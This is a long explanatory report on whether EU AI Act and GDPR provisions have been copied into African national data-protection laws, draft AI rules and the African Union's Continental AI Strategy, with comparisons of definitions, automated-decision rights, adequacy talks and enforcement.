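# Whether European AI Rules Are Being Copied into African AI Strategies and Laws

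## The EU rules and how to tell copying from resemblance

African governments have been writing national strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. The African Union, the continent's intergovernmental organisation, also has a strategy, and several governments have gone on to draft AI laws. Many commentators describe these texts as copies of the rules of the European Union (EU), whose AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, was the world's first comprehensive law on AI. Lawyers use the term "legal transplant" for a rule or legal structure that one country takes from another's law. The broader spread of EU rules outside the bloc is called the "Brussels effect", after the city where the EU's main institutions sit.

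The claim is disputed mainly because two texts can look alike without one being copied from the other. Both may draw on a common source, such as the definition of AI published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Legislators facing the same problem may also reach the same answer independently. The EU text has changed several times since 2021, so an African draft may match a version that the EU later abandoned. The African documents also differ in legal weight. A strategy or policy states a government's plans, a bill is a proposed law before parliament, and only a law in force is binding.

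Some EU provisions protect individuals from discrimination, misuse of their data or unexplained automated decisions. Others, called frontier-risk provisions here, address large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. A country could easily adopt the protections for individuals without the frontier-risk provisions.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into tiers of unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, and duties grow with the risk. Most duties fall on providers, who develop systems or put them on the market, and fewer fall on deployers, who use the systems in their own work.

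Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce protected characteristics
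- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans have exceptions. The last ban dates only from 2026, so an African draft written before then could have copied at most eight. The compliance guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* counts ten bans because it lists the last one's two kinds of material separately. Enforcement has been slow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

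The Act allows high-risk systems only under strict duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device (Annex I). It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of eight areas (Annex III): biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential public and private services, including credit scoring; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, points out that the Act uses the area of use as a proxy for risk instead of measuring the risk itself. A system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The provider decides whether this exemption applies and documents its decision.

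The high-risk tier takes up more of the Act than any other, with 44 of the 113 articles by Crum's count. Providers must run a risk-management system for as long as the AI system is in use, meet quality criteria for training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give deployers instructions, design for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements (Article 43). Providers carry out the check themselves for most Annex III systems. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and products that already need external approval.

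The requirements are abstract, so the scheme relies heavily on technical standards, and a system that meets the official standards counts as compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025 and that the first one, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. A country that copied the high-risk chapter in full would need these standards, or substitutes, to make it work.

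Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who it may affect, what harm it could do to those people, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must then notify the authority of the result. This assessment is different from the data protection impact assessment in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, although since 2026 a deployer may reuse parts of one in the other. African texts often contain some kind of impact assessment, so it matters for later comparisons which of the two it resembles.

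Article 50 sets transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system infers their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits.

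Article 99 sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones.

### Rules for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. Crum traces the addition of these rules to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which exposed a weakness in a law organised around each system's intended use.

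All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53). Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it (Article 54). Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that harm from them could spread at scale. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The provider of such a model must notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception (Article 52). The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as having systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial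 testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack (Article 55).

The Act's main provisions on frontier risk, Articles 51 to 55, are short. Crum notes that the Act barely identifies the systemic risks under international discussion and does not mention threats to human existence. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives more detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter commits providers of systemic-risk models, and only them, to examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these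 models. A country that copied Articles 51 to 55 without the Code would require providers to reduce systemic risk but would define that risk only in general terms.

Supervision is also split between national authorities, which oversee most high-risk systems, and the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the whole EU. No single African state has an equivalent of this EU-wide layer.

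### What applies in December 2026

The EU changed the Act's timetable in the summer of 2026, and many descriptions of the Act still give the old dates. The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, though the European Parliament's briefing wrongly gives 29 May as the date of adoption. According to the law's recitals, the delay was justified because standards were missing and national authorities were being set up slowly, which had made compliance harder than expected.

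The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended Article 113 of the Act.

| Rules | Date of application | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Apply |
| General-purpose models (Articles 51–55) | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Apply |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Apply |
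| Marking of AI output by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Apply |
| Ban on generating non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Apply |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including impact assessments under Article 27 | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Postponed |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Postponed |

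The table has no row for conformity assessment because the omnibus postponed the provider's duty to undergo the assessment but not Article 43, which sets out the procedure. In practice, the assessment is therefore postponed too. A company that sells CV-sorting software in the EU today must follow the bans and the transparency rules but does not have to meet the high-risk duties for another year. Systems already on the market when those duties start will come under them only after a significant change in design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

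The omnibus changed the dates for the high-risk duties but left the duties themselves largely as they were. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers those duties excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and writes that the EU only gained time. A smaller change, to Article 4, could help show when an African law or strategy copied EU wording. The article used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now requires only measures to support that understanding.

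Because of the delay, nobody in the EU has had to comply with the high-risk regime so far, even though it is the best-known part of the Act and the part that foreign observers most often call a model. An African legislature that adopts it now has no European experience of its costs or results to learn from.

### How EU rules are supposed to spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed the theory of the Brussels effect to explain why companies often follow EU rules in countries that do not require them. Almada (2025) sets out the theory's five conditions in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* The EU market must be large enough that companies want to be in it. The EU must have the capacity to write and enforce rules. Those rules must be strict enough that complying with them also satisfies other countries. Companies must not be able to escape the rules by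 moving elsewhere. It must also be hard to make one version of the product for the EU and another for everyone else.

The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide for these reasons, and de jure when other states adopt similar law. A comparison of legal texts can detect only the de jure form. It would miss, for example, that a bank in Nairobi could be using software built to EU requirements regardless of what Kenyan law requires.

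*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the most detailed forecast for AI. It describes four channels for de jure influence. A government may copy the EU text because it expects the text to be good. The EU may promote its approach through international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby their own governments for the same rules, so that local competitors face the same costs. The EU may also attach conditions to trade or treaties. Siegmann and Anderljung expected copying to be the strongest channel, and thought the risk-based approach and the requirements for high-risk systems were the parts most likely to spread. They were unsure about the list of uses in Annex III. Their forecast is based on the 2021 proposal, which predates the chapter on general-purpose models.

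Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accept that the Act may spread but doubt that European values will spread with it, because countries that copy the Act also copy its weaknesses in protecting rights. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights but has a broad power to harmonise rules for its internal market, so it wrote the AI Act mostly as product-safety law, like its rules for toys and machinery. Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works much less well for harms to dignity or privacy, which are hard to measure, or for small harms that add up over many decisions, than it does for a faulty brake. The Act's requirements are also abstract, which leaves companies and private standards bodies to decide in practice what protecting a right means.

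An African state does not face this constraint, since its parliament can legislate on rights directly. Almada and Radu suggest that some governments may follow the EU anyway, because technical expertise is scarce and the EU has already done the work. A parliament with full powers has little reason of its own to choose conformity assessments and product-style market surveillance, so when these appear in an African bill, they are stronger evidence of borrowing than a list of rights would be.

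Crum objects to the picture of the EU as the world's rule-setter. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, which the scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed for situations where many jurisdictions face the same problem and none knows the best solution. In this theory, jurisdictions watch each other, copy what seems useful and keep their own priorities, and the EU learns from the others as well. Crum gives two reasons why AI fits the theory. First, the de facto effect is weaker for AI applications than for a global social network, because companies can adapt them to different national markets quite easily. Second, the Act is mostly procedure, with standards still to come and separate strategies for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. He considers the bans the part that others could most readily reuse.

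The second of these reasons is weaker than the first. Open-ended rules are hard to apply without the institutions around them, but not hard to copy. A government short of drafters may find a ready-made procedure attractive. Crum also treats the two theories as points on a spectrum. His article, like Siegmann and Anderljung's, is a forecast and does not examine African law. Still, a strong Brussels effect should produce texts that follow the Act's structure from the bans to the fines, while experimentalist learning should produce selective borrowing, visible local changes and several foreign sources in one document.

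### The test for copying

Resemblance alone does not show that a country copied an EU rule. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a de jure effect exists only if the EU helped to cause the foreign rule, and that countries with the same worries about AI may have chosen the same solution on their own. The comparisons of African texts therefore use five criteria.

1. **Shared wording.** Distinctive phrases and figures count for more than common ones. "Transparency" and "accountability" appear in almost every AI document. A fine of 7% of worldwide turnover, or a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, is hard to explain by coincidence.
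2. **Shared structure.** A text may use different words and still have the same four tiers, the same eight high-risk areas or the same division of duties between provider and deployer.
3. **Explicit citation of the EU text.** A reference in the document or its official explanation shows that the drafters knew the EU rule. It does not show that they adopted it, since governments also cite foreign laws to reject them.
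4. **Dates that permit copying.** A strategy from 2018 cannot owe anything to the AI Act. Influence can begin before a law is final, however, so for the AI Act the earliest possible date is April 2021, when the proposal came out.
5. **No likelier common source.** If another international text contains the same rule, and the African government helped to adopt it or cites it, the case for copying from the EU becomes much weaker.

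Copying is possible only if the dates fit, and none of the other four criteria is decisive alone. When drafters cite nothing, the strongest evidence is distinctive wording or structure combined with the absence of a source common to both texts. A feature that was in the EU text only in 2021, or only since 2026, also shows which version a drafter used.

The common-source criterion needs the most care, and three international texts come up repeatedly. Two are non-binding recommendations. The OECD Recommendation on AI, adopted in May 2019, sets out principles such as fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO's African members took part in the adoption, which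 makes the text an obvious source for an African strategy. It calls for ethical impact assessments and opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, so an African ban on social scoring is not, by itself, evidence of copying from the AI Act.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty binding on the states that ratify it, and states outside Europe can join. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU, though all EU members belong to it. Almada and Radu studied the December 2023 draft of the convention and found that it starts with principles that apply to every AI system within its scope, such as human dignity, equality and privacy, and then turns to the level of risk. The AI Act sorts systems by risk before deciding which rules apply. An African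 text that starts with general principles and adds risk assessment later is therefore closer to the convention than to the Act.

These sources are not fully independent of the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2020 report in which Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, said that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines influenced the OECD principles. Almada and Radu argue that the EU used the Council of Europe negotiations to bring the convention closer to the AI Act. Where an African text follows one of these documents, the EU may have influenced it indirectly, but the African drafters did not copy EU law.

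### An example: the definition of "AI system"

Almost every AI law begins by defining AI, and similar definitions are easily mistaken for evidence of copying. The main international definitions differ in small ways.

| Text | Distinguishing features of the definition |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | A "machine-based system" that works towards "human-defined objectives" |
| Commission proposal, 2021 | "Software" developed with techniques listed in an annex; also "human-defined objectives" |
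| UNESCO, 2021 | Systems that process data in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour" |
| OECD, revised 2023 | A machine-based system that "infers" how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives"; a separate sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness |
| AI Act, 2024 | Almost the same as the revised OECD text, but with autonomy and adaptiveness inside the main sentence |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Almost identical to the revised OECD text |

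The EU borrowed from the OECD in defining AI. The 2021 proposal already contained the OECD's phrase about human-defined objectives, but it added an annex of techniques covering machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods. Almada and Radu report that the legislators later dropped the annex to align the Act with international definitions, especially the OECD's.

Suppose an African bill of 2025 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Without a citation, this definition would not show whether the bill copied the EU. The bill is recent enough to have copied the AI Act, and the wording is almost identical, but it matches the OECD and Council of Europe texts just as closely. If the bill also described adaptiveness after deployment in the main sentence of the definition, as the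 AI Act does, that would be slight evidence that it drew on the EU text.

A bill that defined AI as software made with techniques listed in a schedule would be much better evidence of copying. None of the other definitions in the table has such a list, and the EU used one only in drafts of its Act. The bill's drafters would most likely have worked from the 2021 proposal, or from another country's law that had copied it, without updating the definition to match the final Act.

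## Data protection laws: the earlier wave of European influence

Most African countries had a data-protection law before any African government drafted a law on AI. The claim that Africa copies EU AI rules rests heavily on this precedent. Data-protection law governs how organisations collect, store and use information about identifiable people. Copying is easier to show in data protection than in AI because most of the African data-protection texts are laws in force and some officials have named their European model.

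### From Convention 108 to the GDPR

The Council of Europe opened Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on data protection, for signature in January 1981. Several African states have since joined it, including Cape Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia. In 1995 the EU adopted Directive 95/46/EC, which required every member state to pass a data-protection law meeting common standards. The Directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection and limited decisions made entirely by computer.

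The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, replaced the Directive in May 2018. It introduced a general duty to report data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours, compulsory impact assessments for risky uses of data, and fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

The African Union wrote its own treaty, usually called the Malabo Convention, after the first of these two EU laws and before the second. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) dates the draft to 2011. The AU adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. Its drafters could use the Directive but not the finished GDPR, and its clause on automated decisions follows the Directive's wording.

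The convention needed 15 ratifications. Mauritania supplied the last in May 2023, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023), and the treaty entered into force that June. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes the delay to the treaty's combination of electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity, which African countries generally regulate in separate laws. Chatham House counted 16 ratifications among the AU's 55 members in October 2025. The Youth Democracy Cohort (2026) reports 20, but the lower number is better documented, since it matches a country-by-country list from the African Union (2024).

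On that list, Kenya and Ethiopia had not signed the convention, and Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified it, so it is an unlikely source for these four countries' data-protection laws. Kenya's law also has rules on breach notification and privacy impact assessments, and Harvard International Review's *The Transformative Impact of AI on African Union Policies* reports that some governments objected to the convention because it lacked them.

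### Two generations of African law

CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (April 2026), a survey by a Strathmore University research centre in Nairobi, counted 44 African countries with a data-protection law and 37 with a working regulator. The payments company Yellow Card counted 45 and 39, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). By these counts, six or seven countries have a law but no working regulator. The newest laws, listed in Tech Economy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws* (2026), are those of Djibouti (June 2025), the Gambia (September 2025) and Burundi (January 2026).

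According to the trade site AlgeriaTech, the first African country to pass a data-protection law was Cape Verde, in 2001. Tunisia passed one three years later, Morocco did so in 2009, and South Africa's law dates from 2013. By AlgeriaTech's count, about 20 countries had a law by 2017, 36 by 2023 and 44 by 2025, so more than half of the 44 first legislated after the EU adopted the GDPR. The earlier laws can only have drawn on older models, such as the Directive, Convention 108 or the national laws of European states.

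Features that first appeared in the GDPR are good evidence that a country drew on it, though a law's date after 2018 does not prove this on its own. Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia all give organisations 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, as the GDPR does. A legislature could choose almost any period, so the shared figure suggests a shared source. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) of 2013, which predates the GDPR, has no such deadline.

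Kenya's rules on impact assessments are even closer to the European text. Section 31 of the 2019 *Data Protection Act*, in Kenya Law's edition, lists four things an assessment must contain: a description of the processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks to people, and the measures to reduce those risks. Article 35 of the GDPR lists the same four in the same order and in nearly the same words. Kenya added a duty to submit the assessment 60 days before processing begins.

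Kenya also meets the test of explicit citation. *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, a page from the Ministry of Sports, Culture and Heritage, says the bill "follows the path taken by the European Union". Immaculate Kassait, then Kenya's Data Commissioner, said the Act largely mirrors the GDPR, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*.

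Several African countries are still revising their data protection laws. Algeria amended its law in July 2025, Angola has drafted an amendment, and Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) reports efforts to amend the laws of Mauritius and Tunisia.

### Decisions made solely by automated means

Article 22 is the part of the GDPR that bears most directly on AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a computer alone, such as an automatic refusal of a loan. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*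 that even then the person must have safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

All four African laws in the table are in force in December 2026.

| Law | Decisions covered | Main differences from Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2016 | "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", with legal or similarly significant effects | |
| South Africa, section 71, 2013 | Solely automated processing "intended to provide a profile", with legal consequences or a substantial effect | Covers only profiling; protects companies as well as people; no exception for consent |
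| Kenya, section 35, 2019 | "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", with legal or significant effects | "Explicit" dropped before "consent"; written notice and a right to reconsideration added |
| Nigeria, section 37, 2023 | "based solely on automated processing of personal data, including profiling", with legal or similarly significant effects | "Explicit" dropped before "consent" |
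| Ethiopia, Proclamation 1321, 2024 | Solely automated processing, including profiling, with legal or similarly significant effects | Same core right, including human intervention, in a law that also requires local data storage |

The first half of section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act is nearly a copy of Article 22 of the GDPR, with the same three exceptions in the same order. The Kenyan exception for consent omits the word "explicit", but this changes little because the Act's general definition of consent already requires it to be express.

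The second half of section 35 requires an organisation to tell the person in writing that it took a fully automated decision. The person can then ask it to reconsider, or to take a new decision that is not fully automated, and the organisation must reply in writing with the steps it took and the outcome. This procedure follows, almost word for word, section 14 of the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018, which Parliament passed while the country was still in the EU. The GDPR has no such procedure. Kenya replaced the British one-month deadlines with a "reasonable period". It also widened the procedure, which in the British Act covered only decisions that a law required or authorised. Kenya's drafters evidently worked from at least two European texts.

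Kenya's General Regulations of 2021 went further than the EU on one point, by turning non-binding text from the GDPR into binding rules. Regulation 22 requires organisations that make automated decisions to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise errors and eliminate discriminatory effects. Most of this language comes from recital 71 of the GDPR, and recitals explain an EU law without binding anyone.

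Nigeria stayed closer to Article 22 of the GDPR. Its main rule, as quoted by the law firm Templars in *Legal Boundaries of AI Driven Recruitment in Nigeria* (2025), adds only the words "of personal data" to the GDPR's description of automated processing. *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023 (NDPA) Restrictions On Automated Data Processing*, a guide by the law firm Adeola Oyinlade & Co, lists the same three exceptions as Article 22: consent, law and contract.

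Ethiopia combined the European right with rules that have no counterpart in the GDPR, which takes a more open approach to international transfers. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Ethiopia* (2026), organisations must store personal data collected in the country on servers there, and need prior approval to send sensitive data abroad. The regulator is the communications authority, not a separate data-protection body.

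Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) descends from the 1995 Directive. Article 15 of the Directive covered automated processing that evaluates a person and gave four examples: performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Section 71 lists all four in the same order, according to the text on acts.co.za, *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013). Neither Article 15 nor section 71 has an exception for consent. South Africa added location, health and personal preferences. These three also appear together, in the same order, in the Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR, so the South African drafters may have consulted that text too. *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* finds that the Act does not explicitly grant a right to have an automated decision explained.

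### Adequacy decisions and other reasons to copy

A country that copied European data-protection law could hope to benefit commercially from easier transfers of personal data from the EU. Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the European Commission can decide that a country outside the EU protects personal data adequately. Companies can then send data there from the EU without further safeguards, such as special contract clauses. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* explains that the Commission proposes the decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the decision, and the Commission adopts it. The Directive already provided for such decisions.

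No African state had obtained an EU adequacy decision by late November 2026, though the law firm Gide notes that several had applied. Kenya has come closest. Šimek's *Opening remarks* at a conference of African data-protection authorities in Nairobi in May 2024 announced the EU's first adequacy talks with an African country. Kassait hoped for a decision in 2025, but the two sides did not announce the conclusion of the technical talks until 16 November 2026, in a *Joint press statement* by Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for justice, and Kassait (2026). Both sides must still complete their formal procedures, and Musoba (2026), in *Kenya and EU Advance Data-Transfer Pact*, stresses that companies cannot yet rely on the arrangement. It would be mutual, with Kenya recognising EU protection in return.

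Kenya wants the adequacy decision mainly for its outsourcing industry. Kenyan call centres that serve European customers handle their personal data, and adequacy should reduce the regulatory hurdles for such work, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). It is less certain that legal alignment leads to market access. Genga's *AI-enhanced cross-border data flows and economic sovereignty in Kenya and South Africa* (2026) examines that assumption for two countries that adopted the EU's conditional approach to data transfers. South Africa has had a law on the European model since 2013 but still has no adequacy decision.

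Adequacy also does not explain why Kenya passed the Act when it did, since the talks began five years later. According to the ministry's page, the government hurried the law through after a dispute over Huduma Namba, a national registration scheme whose opponents feared for the safety of citizens' data. Although this domestic dispute set the timing, much of the Act's text came from European law.

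Nigeria copied the GDPR's adequacy mechanism. Section 42 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (Nigerian Communications Commission copy) allows the national regulator to assess other countries' data protection by criteria close to the GDPR's, including the rule of law and an independent supervisory authority. The regulator may also base its finding on another jurisdiction's adequacy decision. An EU decision on Brazil, for example, could therefore become the basis for allowing data transfers from Nigeria to Brazil.

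The strongest commercial reason for copying the GDPR does not apply to the AI Act. Copying the Act does not give a country's AI companies easier access to the EU market, because they must meet the Act's requirements regardless of their own country's law.

### The record of enforcement

A ruling by Kenya's High Court is the clearest evidence that a borrowed rule can work. The government launched a flagship digital identity card, the Huduma Card, without first assessing its impact on data protection. According to the Lawyers Hub, a legal-policy organisation in Nairobi, Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the rollout because it breached section 31 of the Data Protection Act. Kenya had taken that section almost verbatim from the GDPR.

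Regulators elsewhere have also begun to act. Uganda secured its first criminal conviction under its data-protection law in July 2025, when a court jailed a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent. WeeTracker also reports that Nigeria's regulator fined the pay-television company MultiChoice $500,000 for privacy violations. According to Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, data-protection authorities in Senegal and Morocco took action against the use of facial recognition, an early case of these laws being applied to AI.

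Nigeria's competition and consumer-protection agency, not its data-protection regulator, imposed the country's $220 million fine on Meta, although the case did concern the handling of users' data. The fine is therefore not straightforward evidence for AlgeriaTech's claim that African data-protection law now has force. AlgeriaTech also reports investigations of 1,368 Nigerian organisations, a figure that is a better measure of the data-protection regulator's reach than of the penalties that followed.

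African legislatures often reduced the GDPR's penalties when they copied its duties. The EU's maximum is the higher of €20 million and 4% of worldwide turnover. Nigeria's is the higher of a fixed sum and 2% of annual gross revenue. The fixed sum is larger for organisations "of major importance", a category that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained* likens to the EU's rules for very large online platforms. Kenya's regulator can fine a company up to 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so even the largest company faces a maximum fine of roughly $40,000.

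Budgets and staffing are harder to compare than fines because many regulators publish little about their work. Paradigm Initiative, a digital-rights group, complained that African authorities' activities, unlike those of their European counterparts, were "shrouded in secrecy", according to Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*. A few well-publicised cases cannot show how often the authorities enforce the law, and some critics also cite this gap when arguing against new AI laws.

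### How data-protection law already governs AI

Data-protection law applies to any AI system that uses personal data. This includes much of the AI that affects individuals directly, such as credit scoring, recruitment software and face recognition. Templars notes that Nigeria has no statute mainly about AI, so the limits on automated hiring come from the Data Protection Act. In *Artificial Intelligence has POPIA implications*, the law firm Webber Wentzel explains that South African businesses must make sure their AI systems comply with POPIA, above all section 71. The Blavatnik School points out that Ethiopia's right against automated decisions would be relevant to any use of algorithmic risk scores in bail or sentencing.

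Kenya's regulator has explained in most detail how data protection law applies to AI. In July 2026 the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner published its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the duties of organisations that develop, buy or use AI under the 2019 Act. The guidance treats an AI system's predictions about an identifiable person as personal data, so people can ask to see them and have them corrected. A hospital may not simply hand patient records to a company that wants to train a commercial diagnostic tool, because it collected the records for another purpose. An insurer whose system rejects a claim must tell the claimant that the decision was automated, explain the main factors and, if asked, have a qualified person review the claim afresh.

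Parts of the guidance go beyond the Act. Section 35 permits fully automated decisions on the basis of contract, law or consent, but the guidance calls for meaningful human involvement in every significant decision. It also requires an explanation of the decision's logic on request, which is not in section 35. The Act is binding and the guidance is the regulator's interpretation of it, so a court could reject the stricter reading.

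The guidance also draws on sources other than the GDPR. Its definition of AI is nearly identical to the OECD's 2019 definition but omits the words "human-defined". Its terms "AI provider", "AI deployer" and "high-risk AI application" resemble those of the AI Act, and its high-risk examples include credit scoring and employment, which Annex III of the Act also lists. However, it defines high risk by the danger to people's rights and has no product-style conformity assessment. Some of the AI Act's vocabulary has entered Kenyan practice through a data-protection regulator, without parliament voting on an AI law.

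Data-protection law covers only part of what the AI Act does. The right against automated decisions may not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, and the laws do not apply to AI that uses no personal data. The laws do cover the most capable models if developers train them on personal data, but the resulting duties concern the people whose data is used. None of the four African laws requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to protect the model against theft because of that risk.

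## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is the continent's shared policy on AI. The Executive Council of the African Union (AU), where all 55 member states have a seat, adopted it in Accra, Ghana, at a session on 18–19 July 2024. As of December 2026, it remains a policy that binds no member state, whereas the Malabo Convention is a treaty that governments sign and ratify. The foreword urges countries to speed up the Strategy's "domestication", meaning carrying it out through their own strategies and laws. Any EU rule in the Strategy would therefore have legal effect in an African country only once that country adopted it.

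### What the Strategy recommends

The Strategy has five focus areas:

- using AI for development, especially in agriculture, health, education, public services and climate adaptation
- reducing the risks of AI
- building up energy supply, computing power, data and skills
- cooperating within Africa and with other regions
- attracting public and private investment

A later chapter adds governance and regulation as a sixth. Only three of the AU's fifteen action areas are mainly about rules: governance, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security. Most of the others concern the spread of AI and the means to develop it.

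The AU recommends five steps on regulation. Governments should first apply their existing laws, including those on data protection, consumer protection, competition and cybersecurity, and amend them where necessary. They should then look for gaps in areas such as protections for gig workers, standards for government purchases of AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. The other steps are a national AI strategy based on open public consultation, tools such as impact assessments, and continuing research led by Africans.

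A government that took the first step could end up applying rules derived from the GDPR to AI, although the Strategy never mentions the GDPR. As Akana and King'ori emphasise, the Strategy relies heavily on data-protection law, the area where African borrowing from Europe is clearest.

The AU also proposes independent national bodies to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and offer redress. Public registers would list the AI systems in use, the groups they may affect, any incidents, and ways to complain. Companies could try out AI in regulatory sandboxes, under close monitoring and for a limited time or in a limited area. None of these proposals comes with draft legal text, penalties or a deadline for individual governments.

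### How the AU wrote it

The process began in 2019, when an AU committee on communication and information technology met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and requested a working group on AI to study a common African position, a training programme and a think tank. In 2021 the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and an AU panel on emerging technologies published a report on AI for Africa's social and economic development.

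The committee approved a conceptual framework for the Strategy in November 2023. The Executive Council endorsed the framework and told the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, to produce the full text quickly. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 on benefits, risks and ethics, capabilities, and cooperation. A draft was ready in May, and the Strategy was adopted in July.

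AUDA-NEPAD also produced a separate AI roadmap and white paper in February 2024. *Democratic AI governance* (Unver, 2025), which compares the EU and AU approaches, treats the Strategy as the outcome of that roadmap. The link is probably looser, because the Strategy cites AUDA-NEPAD's 2021 report but neither of the 2024 documents, and its drafters describe the conceptual framework and the consultations as their starting point, although AUDA-NEPAD staff contributed to the text.

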